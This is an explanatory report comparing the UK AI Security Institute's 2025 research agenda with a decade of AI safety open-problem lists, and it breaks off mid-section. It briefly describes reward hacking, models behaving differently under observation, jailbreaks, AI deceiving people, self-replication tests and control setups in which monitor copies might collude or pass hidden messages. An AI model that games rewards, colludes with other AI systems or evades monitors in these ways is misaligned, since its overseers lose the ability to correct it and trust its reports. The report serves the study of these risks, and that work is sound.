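# The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 research agenda compared with the AI safety community's open-problem lists

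## The institute, research agendas and open-problem lists

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests the most advanced AI systems, often before companies release them, and looks for ways to reduce the dangers it finds. On 6 May 2025 it published *Our Research Agenda*, which describes the risks it studies and the remedies it is working on. AI safety is the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems. Academics, nonprofits, funders and AI companies had by then been publishing lists of the field's unsolved problems for ten years, mostly in the hope that others would solve them. Some of the institute's plans had appeared on these lists years earlier, though the agenda leaves out some of the lists' questions.

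### A research body without legal powers

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the OECD dates to April 2023 and which the government soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, straight after an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, ministers put the taskforce "on a permanent footing" (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the work of finding new uses for AI in public services stayed with civil servants in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department.

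DSIT wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the new body would test advanced AI systems, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and academics. The institute would not regulate anyone, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

Three years later, the institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In 2026 it lost early access to new American models for 17 days. A committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treated the missing legal power as one of ten gaps in British AI policy in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The government may be moving to close that gap. In October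 ministers proposed a new clause for a cyber security bill that would let them inspect AI companies and test their products, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

The AI Security Institute is large by the standards of government research on AI safety. In June 2026 its website listed a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Its place in government is less settled. In July 2026 ministers announced that they would divide DSIT's functions among other departments (UK government, *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). As of 30 November, the web page on its site for de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still listed DSIT as the institute's parent department.

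### The change of name

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" to "Security" in a speech to the Munich Security Conference. Kyle said the new name "brings us into line with what most people would expect" of such a body (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He said its scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and how AI could undermine human control. He added that they were not politicians, and should not be, and that they were not working on freedom of speech or on what counts as bias or discrimination.

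The UK government's press release from the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says more bluntly that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also includes Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had already dropped bias as a focus by early 2025. In the 2023 founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had put biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things the institute would test for, and had suggested building tools to check training data for bias. The published remit therefore narrowed at some point, which drew criticism.

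Kyle kept loss of control within the institute's remit, although the word "security" might suggest a focus on hackers and terrorists. He told the same audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and research on preventing that takes up a large share of the agenda the institute published twelve weeks later.

### Plans and invitations

A research agenda states what an organisation means to work on, while an open-problem list sets out unsolved questions for other people to work on. The two can have the same headings and questions, but a gap means something different in each. An organisation may leave a question out of its agenda because it lacks the staff, or because someone else is better placed to answer it. DSIT said in 2023 that the institute would concentrate on research that academia and industry could not do or were not doing. Limited staff and other people's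 expertise are not reasons to leave a question out of an open-problem list, since adding one takes only a paragraph. Whoever wrote the list probably thought a missing question was unimportant or already being dealt with, or did not think of it.

The AI Security Institute's research agenda is mainly a plan. The institute calls it a "snapshot in time" of current priorities, and nearly every research team's section lists future objectives, which the institute introduces as a sample of topics "we plan to address". The agenda also makes an appeal to outsiders. In a statement reprinted in techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said that she and her colleagues wanted "to galvanise other research bodies".

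A day later, the institute's alignment team posted something much closer to an open-problem list on LessWrong, a web forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work. The team said it would look for gaps in existing proposals for making AI trustworthy and pay specialists from other fields to fill those gaps. The post ends with thirteen problems the team would "like to see solved", seven experimental and six theoretical. The team admitted that many were still too vague to work on.

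Both documents include an open question about debate, a training method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge and the winner gets the reward, in the hope that honest argument wins. Theorists have found that a dishonest debater can quickly (in polynomial time) build an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need impossibly long (exponential time) to find the flaw. Nobody knew whether real AI systems would produce these "obfuscated arguments". The agenda, published on a Tuesday, lists this as one of the things the institute needs to find out before it can rely on debate. The alignment team's post, published the next day, offers the question to anyone who wants it and suggests building a dataset to check.

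The institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, further blurs the line between a research agenda and an open-problem list. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* describes the work it wants to fund. Outsiders do the research, as with an open-problem list, but the institute pays for it, which gives its chosen questions a better claim to be priorities than questions that are only listed.

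### What the terms mean

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The language model GPT-2, for example, was at the frontier in 2019 but is now far behind it.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For example, the AI Security Institute says its staff and government partners wrote questions asking for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded or repeated the questions to make a large set and put them to various models. Another language model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers reflects badly on the model's training, but it does not show that the answers would help a real embezzler very much. The institute notes that the tests used only single text questions, with no follow-up.

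Whether the help matters depends on *uplift*, meaning how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already have. A model that explains a crime perfectly provides no uplift if the same explanation is the first result in a web search. Measuring uplift requires human participants, because a model's score on a hacking exam would not show how much it helps people. The institute planned studies in which relative beginners attempt hacking tasks, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. If, to use invented figures, 20 out of 100 people finished a task with the internet alone and 35 out of 100 finished it with the model, the uplift would be 15 percentage points.

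*Safeguards* are technical measures meant to stop people misusing or attacking an AI system. One kind is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The institute's staff tried to break early versions of a classifier system made by the AI company Anthropic. Such attacks usually worked at the time of the renaming, and Kyle said in Munich that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to them.

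Safeguards defend against human adversaries, while *alignment* and *control* deal with the possibility that the AI system itself is the problem. Alignment means making AI systems that do not try to act against what people intend. For example, an aligned system would tell its operators the truth if they asked whether a plan it had proposed was dangerous. Control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were misaligned, for instance by having a second AI system monitor it.

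The last term comes from older industries. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. The institute's control team outlined one for an imaginary case, an AI agent at work inside an AI company, where the worry is that it might leak sensitive data. The argument rests on a test in which a "red team", a group playing the attacker, tries to get the data out. Three things then have to be true:

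1. The red team got the model to perform at its full ability.
2. The protective measures work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
3. The company was cautious in going from the test results to the probability of a real leak.

If the first claim fails, the other two give little assurance, because the company has measured its defences against an attacker weaker than the one it faces. The institute calls an outline like this a safety case *sketch*. Nobody can yet supply all the evidence for it, and much of its value is in showing which evidence is missing. The alignment team produced its thirteen open problems by sketching a safety case for debate and listing what the sketch lacked.

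### Deciding what came from where

Comparing the agenda with older lists requires two judgements about each question on those lists. The first is what happened to it in the agenda. A question is *adopted* if the institute kept it in substance, *reframed* if the institute kept it but changed its purpose, scope or method, and *omitted* if it is absent from the published text.

The AI Security Institute adopted debate, which researchers proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The institute wants to use it for the same purpose. It reframed interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The ambitious version of that project is to take a network apart until people can read all of it like a program. The institute asks only for a way to find the situations in which a model would behave maliciously, and says this should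 not require full "decompilation" of the network. The agenda omits bias, which was in the 2023 founding paper.

"Omitted" here means missing from the published agenda; the institute's staff may still work on the subject. The agenda has a section for every kind of risk the institute studies except what it calls dual-use science, which includes the danger of AI helping to make biological weapons. The institute defines that risk in one sentence and declines in a footnote to say more. It also warns that it cannot publish the full scope of its research. A minister has said on the record that bias is excluded. Most omissions have no such explanation, so readers cannot tell from the public record whether the institute dropped the subject or chose to keep quiet about it.

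The second judgement is whether the institute got the question from the earlier source. The evidence can be a *trace*, such as a citation, a shared author or a distinctive term, or mere *overlap*, where two documents resemble each other and nothing else connects them. Either is stronger evidence when the resemblance would be unlikely if the institute had never seen the earlier work.

The institute would be very unlikely to have included debate in its agenda if the safety community's lists had never existed. It cites the 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*, and the paper's first author, Geoffrey Irving, is the institute's chief scientist. "Obfuscated arguments" is also not a phrase that two groups would coin independently. The evidence is weaker for distribution shift, the problem of an AI system encountering situations in use that differ from those in its training. It was on AI safety lists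 long before 2025, and the institute plans to work on it. But the agenda has no citation for it, and the term is standard across machine learning, where people worry about the problem for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The institute's researchers would very likely have written about it without any safety list, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

Even a clear trace of earlier work shows only that the authors knew that work, not how they learned of it. Irving had helped invent debate before the institute hired him, so he did not need to learn about it from a list of open problems. People moving between organisations may explain as much of the agenda as anything they read.

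The traces of influence are also unevenly spread. The agenda cites only two papers by author and year, the one on debate and a 2023 paper on obfuscated arguments, and both citations are in the alignment section. With so few references, the agenda would contain few traces of its sources, whatever its authors had read. For cyber-attacks, crime or persuasion, the evidence for influence has to come from shared authors and unusual vocabulary. Where those are missing too, we can show only that the agenda and the lists overlap.

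## 2015 to April 2025: the open-problem lists that came before the agenda

Researchers who worried in 2015 about very capable AI systems had none to experiment on, so they mostly wrote about hypothetical machines. The most abstract of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its agent foundations agenda, which MIRI circulated around the start of 2015, set out mathematical questions about how an ideal reasoning machine should work. A typical question was how to handle logical uncertainty. Suppose a machine has to bet on whether a very distant digit of pi is a 7, and has no time to compute it. Standard probability theory is little help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. MIRI wanted a theory of how to bet sensibly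 in such cases.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described MIRI's work as "at a more philosophical level" than its own, and noted that MIRI had not focused much on modern machine learning. It also mentioned a 2015 open letter about reaping the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls, which 8,600 people had signed. The research priorities that accompanied the letter covered several other subjects and discussed accidents only briefly.

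### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wanted to give people who build machine learning systems some safety problems they could start on immediately. The six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought talk of superintelligent machines had made the subject needlessly speculative, and wrote that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by the stage of the design where things went wrong, which gave them five problems, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

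The designer may have given the robot the wrong goal, for example by overlooking *negative side effects*. If the robot earns reward only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every possible harm. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore considers penalising change in general. In the simplest version, the robot loses reward in proportion to d(s, s₀), the distance between the present state of the room, s, and its state at the start, s₀. But this robot would also resist changes that other people make, since those increase the distance too. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. But standing still can also do damage, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

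A designer can also choose a goal that invites *reward hacking*, where the system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more of them. If the designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues listed six general causes, such as the robot's partial view of the office, that make a good goal hard to write even for a careful designer. One remedy they suggested was a tripwire, a loophole that the designer leaves in on purpose and monitors, stopping the system if it uses it. They added that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and avoid it.

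*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training an AI system when its designer knows what good work looks like but can't practically check for it often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside lost phones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask about every object on the floor. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed studying a simpler version in which a system sees its reward only some of the time and has to work out what predicts it. In a first experiment, researchers could reveal the reward in a random 10% of attempts at balancing a pole and see whether the system learns nearly as fast as it would if the reward were always visible.

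The other two problems can arise even when the designer has written down the right goal, because the system still has to learn how to reach it. *Safe exploration* means trying things out without doing serious harm. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers usually handled such cases by programming the system to avoid each specific danger, such as by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if the engineers can think of every danger beforehand, which is unlikely for a system running a power grid.

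The last problem is *distributional shift*, when conditions in use differ from those in training. Harsh cleaning materials that worked on a factory floor could do a lot of harm in an office, and a robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues asked for a system that often performs well in new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly. Some of them had seen speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones and often assign high confidence to their mistakes.

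The list is short partly because it covers only accidents, which the authors define as cases where an AI system causes harm its designer did not intend. That definition excludes someone using an AI system to commit a crime. The authors supported work on abuse, security, privacy, fairness, transparency and policy, but gave each only a line or so near the end. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) took three of the five problems, matched each with a real-world case, and looked for aspects of the case that existing frameworks did not adequately address.

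In their list, Amodei and colleagues thanked Geoffrey Irving, now the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, for "helpful discussions". This is weak evidence of a connection between the list and the institute's agenda, since anyone in Irving's position would be expected to know the most commonly cited list in the field.

### Politics and survival

In 2018, Ortega and Maini, two researchers at the AI company DeepMind, sorted safety problems differently. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) explains their scheme with a robot vacuum cleaner. If the robot earns reward for collecting dirt, it might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever, which is a *specification* problem. If it breaks a vase because it met no vases in training, that is a *robustness* problem. The third category, *assurance*, covers whether people can understand the robot and switch it off.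 Amodei and colleagues had touched on these matters but had not given them a heading. Most of the institute's testing would later fall under assurance.

Allan Dafoe's governance agenda, which Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published in the same year, was mostly about people. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) reports that Dafoe divided the subject into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. His concerns included job losses, inequality, shifts in national power and the possibility that developers racing one another would sacrifice safety. Technical experiments could not settle such questions, and most of them call for economists and political scientists.

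In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger judged 29 existing research directions by a more drastic standard, which was how much each might help humanity survive. A popular, well-funded and scientifically interesting direction could therefore rate poorly if it did little for human survival. They introduced the term "prepotence" to describe the threat without guessing how future AI would work. A prepotent technology is, roughly, one that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. For each direction, Critch and Krueger gave a motivating scenario and some existing work to build on.

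### Twelve problems, with marks

By 2021 researchers had large language models to study, which had begun to surprise their developers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) offered a revised list of problems in machine learning (ML) safety "with the benefit of five years of hindsight". Its four authors came from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, and two of them, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 list.

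"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" arranges 12 problems under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. A footnote explains the headings using the example of a wet floor. It defines the risk from a hazard as the product of how common the hazard is, how exposed people are to it and how much harm it does. Robustness research makes systems less vulnerable, just as young adults are less likely than old people to be badly hurt by a fall. Monitoring reduces exposure, as a warning sign does. Systemic safety research improves the surroundings, as a fan that dries the floor does. Alignment research makes the AI system itself less hazardous, but the footnote gives no wet-floor equivalent for it.

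The problem of hidden functions in a model, listed under monitoring, shows how far the field had moved since the cleaning robot. GPT-3, an early large language model, learned to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. Users of another system discovered only after its release that adding the name of a video game engine to their requests produced much better pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues inferred that a future model might be good at something dangerous, such as explaining how to build a bomb, without its makers knowing.

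They suggested that large research groups start scanning models for abilities that nobody had yet observed, especially hazardous ones. A researcher could test a scanner by hiding a function in a model and seeing if the scanner finds it. They also thought that a model might one day behave differently under observation, and pointed out that Volkswagen had built cars to get around emissions monitoring. The institute later did much of this scanning for the UK government through its evaluations. This overlap isn't evidence of influence, since testing a powerful product for dangers is an obvious idea.

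The two problems under systemic safety are about the world around the AI system. One is to use machine learning for cyber defence, such as by finding and patching insecure code. The other is to help political leaders make better decisions, with tools for forecasting events and raising considerations the leaders had missed. Hendrycks and colleagues called the second speculative, but included it because misunderstandings between governments had brought several close calls during the Cold War, even though nuclear weapons themselves had been reliable throughout.

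An appendix gives each problem one to three points for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection, which means noticing unusual inputs or behaviour, got three points each for importance and tractability. Defending models against adversarial attacks got only one point for neglectedness, because it was already among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. "Value clarification", which means using AI to help people work out what their goals should be, got three points for neglectedness and one for tractability. The scores are rough, and the authors warned that if everybody followed them, the neglected problems would suddenly become crowded. Still, unlike an unranked list, they help a newcomer choose where to begin.

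### Two hundred questions about language models

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, April 2024) left out robots and argued that language models had brought problems that earlier lists did not discuss. It had 42 authors, most of them at universities. The last named was Krueger, who had co-written the 2020 report on human survival with Critch. The main text runs to about 100 pages and contains more than 200 research questions, each meant to be about the right size for a dissertation.

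"Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models" groups its questions into 18 challenges in three categories. Seven are about the science of language models, such as the lack of a reliable way to measure what a model can do. Six are about the methods developers use, including weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safety training with prompts. The last five are about society: whose values a model should have, criminal and military uses, bias and other reasons not to trust a model, effects on jobs and education, and the lack of governance. A challenge qualified as "foundational" if assuring safety would be very difficult without overcoming it. The paper also prioritizes problems that were ready for research and not speculative, so in this respect it is closer to the 2016 list than to MIRI's.

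Their first challenge is to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. If a user types in a few words with their translations into an invented language, the model may be able to continue the pattern without any change to its parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training. Anwar and colleagues described two rival explanations. The model may match the prompt to a pattern it already picked up from its training data, or training may have produced a learning procedure inside the model that learns the new task from the examples.

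They cited a good deal of evidence that the second explanation is possible. For example, Bai and colleagues had proved that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can imitate gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. With 2L layers, it can carry out L steps of gradient descent on a small two-layer network. The proof does not show whether training on ordinary text produces a transformer that does this, which was one of the questions the authors left open.

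The answer matters for safety because users write the prompts. If for any behavior there is a prompt that makes the model do it, then nobody can completely prevent *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Another mathematical result pointed in that direction. Petrov and colleagues had shown in 2024 that a fairly small transformer can approximate any continuous function if it gets the right prompt. But they had set the transformer's parameters by hand, and the prompts were unrealistically long. Anwar and colleagues therefore asked whether ordinary training could produce a model with the same weakness, and whether shorter prompts would be enough.

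This entry shows why the list is so long. A single challenge raises questions for theorists, interpretability researchers, and people who study training data. The paper covers each in a paragraph or more and cites dozens of other papers. This is very useful for a doctoral student looking for a topic, but less so for a manager deciding what ten people should do next year.

### Chips, audits and other tools for government

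Anwar and colleagues devoted one of their 18 challenges to governance. Three months later, Reuel, Bucknall and their 31 co-authors published a whole list on *technical AI governance*, meaning technical work that helps people govern AI. For example, if a law requires companies to report very large training runs, someone has to find a way to check whether a company has reported all of them. The authors came from universities, nonprofits and a few companies, and five of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had also worked on the earlier list.

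There was little to build on. The authors searched two academic databases for papers on technical work in AI governance, and no titles or abstracts matched. They drew up categories of their own and revised them in discussions with more than 30 researchers and practitioners. The result is a grid. One side has six *capacities*, which are things that a government or an auditor may need to be able to do. The other has four *targets*, the parts of an AI system on which they may need to do them. Two of the capacities, turning policy goals into technical requirements and monitoring the AI industry as a whole, apply to every target. The other four make 16 boxes, and each of these has at least one open problem in it:

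| | Data | Computing hardware | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessment** | Finding harmful or unlicensed training data | Telling AI training from other work on the same chips | Making evaluations reliable | Measuring effects on users and society |
| **Access** | Letting outsiders study private datasets | Sharing public computers fairly | Letting auditors examine a company's model | Studying user logs without exposing users |
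| **Verification** | Proving what data went into a model | Checking where a chip is | Proving that a model has a claimed property | Proving that the audited model is the one in use |
| **Security** | Stopping attackers from extracting training data | Making hardware that resists tampering | Preventing theft of a model | Making models that resist harmful modification |

Each box comes with numbered questions. There are 68 of them before the chapter on security even begins.

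Locating chips is a good example. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, but in 2024 smuggling them was straightforward, and once a chip had left the country nobody could be sure where it was. Reuel and colleagues described a possible solution in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so if a reply arrives within that time, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places could narrow the location further. To check that a buyer has not split up a large order and resold it, an inspector could set a computing task that only a large number of chips in the same building could finish in time.

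The paper left open whether any of this would work and whether governments should do it. Some of the tools could do harm. For example, a mechanism that lets a regulator see what a chip is doing might also let a government spy on legitimate users. Some goals also conflict, since giving outside auditors more access to a model may make the model harder to protect from theft. The paper left out work that only makes AI systems themselves safer, so its list mostly complements the one by Anwar and colleagues.

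In a policy brief at the end of their paper, Reuel and colleagues also recommended that AI safety institutes do their own research on technical AI governance, "beyond their current focus on performing evaluations". Because the recommendation is meant for organisations like the AI Security Institute, it is a clearer test of the institute's agenda than most of the field's questions. If technical governance has only a small place in that agenda, the reason is unlikely to be that nobody had suggested it.

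### Company lists and a funder's offer

In January 2025 the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic published its own list, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. Team members wrote down open problems they considered important, then sorted them into what they called a "tasting menu". Many were problems the team wanted solved but did not have the capacity to work on, and it made clear that it was not offering support to people who took them up. The list shows what people inside a leading AI company thought would be useful to such a company, which outsiders had often found hard to judge.

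The headings are evaluating capabilities, evaluating alignment, AI control, scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and miscellaneous. Most topics come with a question in plain English, such as "What are our models 'thinking' when they generate outputs?" Under control, the team discussed having one AI system check the work of another. A developer could use GPT-3.5, which is weaker but trusted, to screen code from a possibly malicious GPT-4. A second copy of GPT-4 could do the screening instead, but the two copies might collude. One suggestion was to paraphrase the first copy's output before the second sees it, which would make it harder to pass a hidden message.

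The team's treatment of scalable oversight goes well beyond the 2016 version. Amodei and colleagues had worried about checks that were too expensive to carry out often. Anthropic added the case in which the check is wrong in a predictable way and the model knows it. A student who is cleverer than the teacher may learn to write answers that get good marks even when the student knows that they are mistaken. The team proposed an experiment on this in four steps:

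1. Take a task with a reliable measure of success, and put deliberate errors into the measure.
2. Make sure that the model understands the errors, for example by describing some of them in its instructions.
3. Train the model on the faulty measure, perhaps with debate or another method that might make up for the faults.
4. Test the model on the original, reliable measure.

If the model does well in the last step, the method has kept it from exploiting the errors. Researchers want to know what happens when people cannot judge an AI system's work, but an experiment needs someone who can. This design meets both needs because the researchers know the right answers but withhold them from the training.

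Anthropic's team said that tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons should be done in secure laboratories and in coordination with governments. It encouraged outsiders to measure other abilities, such as doing original research or completing long tasks without help. This division suits a government institute with access to classified knowledge, but also means that some of the most important work could never appear in full on a public list.

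Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety research, had already supported some of the people who wrote the lists. Hendrycks held one of its fellowships in 2021, and Reuel and two of her co-authors acknowledged funding from it. In February 2025 it published a request for proposals in technical AI safety, with 21 research areas and about $40 million for grants. Like the institute's Alignment Project, the request combined a list of open problems with funding to work on them.

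The last major document before the institute's agenda was Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from April. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The company's researchers limited themselves to harms large enough to affect humanity as a whole, and divided the risks into four kinds:

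- *Misuse*, as when a criminal gets an AI system to help with an attack.
- *Misalignment*, as when an AI system deceives the people in charge of it.
- *Mistakes*, as when a system causes harm that neither it nor its users foresaw.
- *Structural risks*, which come from the way that many people, companies and AI systems interact, so that nobody in particular is at fault.

They concentrated on the first two, misuse and misalignment. To prevent misuse, they planned to identify a model's dangerous capabilities early and keep them from people who would abuse them, with measures including security against theft, access restrictions, monitoring, and changes to the model itself. Against misalignment, they proposed two lines of defence. Developers should try to build an aligned model through better oversight and training, and, in case that fails, use monitoring and access controls to limit what a misaligned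 model could do. They ended by outlining how these parts could go into a safety case for an AGI system.

DeepMind's document is a company's plan more than an invitation to others, and of all the documents from the decade it has the most in common with the institute's agenda. Both cover misuse and misalignment, prepare for the possibility that alignment fails, and have safety cases as their end goal. The overlap is probably due to people at the companies and the institute reading the same papers. DeepMind's document is unlikely to be a source for the agenda, which came out only about a month later, when the ideas were already in circulation. Anthropic's list, for example, had included control alongside alignment in January.

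### Ten years of lists

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote about an imaginary robot and recommended experiments in toy worlds with blocks and vases. By 2024, Anwar and colleagues were writing about language models that the public was already using. Misuse rose from a brief mention in 2016 to one of the 18 challenges in 2024 and one of DeepMind's two main concerns in 2025, probably because real products have hostile users. The later lists included little of MIRI's kind of mathematics, although Anwar and colleagues kept some room for theory.

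The lists also grew, from five problems in 2016 to 12 in 2021 and more than 200 questions in 2024. Part of this growth came from progress, because researchers who understand a problem better can split it into smaller ones. But longer lists make influence harder to detect. If the institute had adopted four of the five problems on a short list, that would be fairly good evidence that the list influenced the agenda. When a list covers topics from in-context learning to warfare and the economics of education, almost any agenda on AI risk will overlap with it, even if nobody at the institute read it. Long lists are more useful for studying omissions, because if a topic appears on list after list but not in the agenda, the institute's staff had very probably heard of it.

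The problems on the lists also came to require more work, and eventually funding was available for it. In 2016 a reader could find ideas for experiments with an Atari game. By 2024 the questions were big enough for a dissertation, which meant several years of work. In early 2025 someone with a good idea about AI control could find the problem on a company's list and apply to a foundation for money to work on it.

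## May 2025: what the institute's agenda contains

The institute's agenda of 6 May 2025 covers eleven areas of work. Six are *risk domains*, the kinds of harm the institute wants to understand and measure. Two are about measurement itself, and three are *solution areas*, where it looks for ways to prevent harm. Tom Whittaker of the law firm Burges Salmon summarises the plan in *UK AI Security Institute Research Agenda published* as covering what the risks are, what developers and governments should do about them, and how the institute will get its answers into use.

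| | Area | Subject | Example the institute gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk domains** | Cyber misuse | AI that helps people attack computer systems | Experts in hacking and AI probe a model together to find the most it can do |
| | Dual-use science | AI that is very good at science, and its misuse | None |
| | Criminal misuse | AI that helps with a range of crimes | Asking models for help with crimes |
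| | Autonomous systems | AI that acts harmfully without real human oversight, or misuse that gets out of control | 50 tasks on whether AI could copy itself across the internet |
| | Societal resilience | Effects of widespread AI use on the economy and society | None |
| | Human influence | AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people | A chat game in which a person or an AI may lie to a detective |
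| **Measurement** | Science of evaluations | Whether tests of AI are accurate and useful | A statistical model for learning from very few results |
| | Capabilities post-training | Getting a model to show its full ability | None |
| **Solution areas** | Safeguard analysis | Technical barriers to misuse and attack | A public set of harmful tasks for AI agents |
| | Control | Limits on misaligned AI | A safety case sketch about leaks of data |
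| | Alignment | AI that does not try to cause harm, starting with honesty | A narrower goal for interpretability research |

The institute sorts risks by the harm they lead to, whereas Amodei and colleagues sorted problems by where in the design process something went wrong. Under the institute's approach, one technical weakness can matter to several teams. For example, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training might help a hacker, a fraudster or someone trying to make a weapon. The safeguards team studies such tricks and works with the cyber and dual-use science teams to decide which attacks are the most dangerous.

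Some areas were much further along than others. The cyber team had already built more than 80 automated tests. Societal resilience was new in 2025, and its first objective was to work out what evidence would show how people and businesses were using AI.

### How the institute chose its risks

The AI Security Institute names three factors that it considers when it decides what to work on:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security;
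- whether the most advanced AI capabilities make the risk particularly worse;
- whether a government-backed research organisation is the best body to deliver the solution.

The institute's factors for choosing risks are sensible, but a reader can't use them to repeat the selection, only to judge whether the chosen risks seem to fit. The institute does not explain how it weighs the factors against each other or name any risk it considered and rejected. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues scored every problem on their 2021 list, so anyone who disagreed could point to a particular score.

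Most of them do, and an AI system that helps someone attack critical national infrastructure is a clear case. Parts of the human influence work are harder to place. The team plans to study whether people who take advice from AI models about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Bad career advice is rarely a severe harm, so the subject probably qualifies because so many people ask for advice.

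The institute expected the list of domains to change as it heard from government, the public and national security staff. It said it was exploring ways to help combat AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but did not make this a seventh domain. It set out its approach to the subject in a December 2025 post, listed in its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*.

### How the research is supposed to change anything

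The institute can't order anyone to act on its findings, so it lists three "routes to impact". The first is *state awareness*, which means keeping officials up to date on what AI systems can do so that they can base policy on the facts. The main audiences are the rest of the British government, the US government and national security agencies.

*International protocols* are standards and good practices that the institute draws from its research and tries to get companies and other governments to adopt. In July 2025, for instance, it reported on an international exercise on how to test AI agents, which covered fraud, cyber-attacks and leaks of sensitive information.

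The institute also wants to be an independent technical partner to AI companies. It tests their most advanced models, tells them about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and shares what it knows about fixing them, all of which depends on the companies' goodwill.

Much of the alignment work is mathematical and will not soon produce findings that ministers or companies can use. For this work the institute has another plan, described under solutions, to get outside researchers working on specific problems through "problem books and grants". The open problems in *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, which the institute posted on LessWrong a day later, are the closest thing to such a problem book.

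### Inside the criminal misuse entry

Ten of the eleven areas have their own entry, each with a problem statement, a research focus, and lists of methods and future objectives. Eight of these entries also include at least one example of the team's work. The entry on criminal misuse is typical.

In its problem statement, the institute says that AI could help criminals do more than they can with the internet alone, but that it is unsure which crimes AI will help most, what would happen as a result and which technical remedies would work. The team therefore wants to measure this uplift by experiment and to develop "agile threat models". A threat model describes who might do harm, how they would do it and where AI would help them.

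The methods come under three headings:

1. To understand the risk, the team works with the Home Office, the police and national security staff to map how criminals might use AI. It looks for the steps where a model gives much more help than the internet or the dark web.
2. To test models, it asks them for help with crimes, both before and after their release. It also runs exercises in which experts probe how much more a model would let a criminal do.
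3. To reduce the risk, it tells developers which criminal requests their models fail to refuse.

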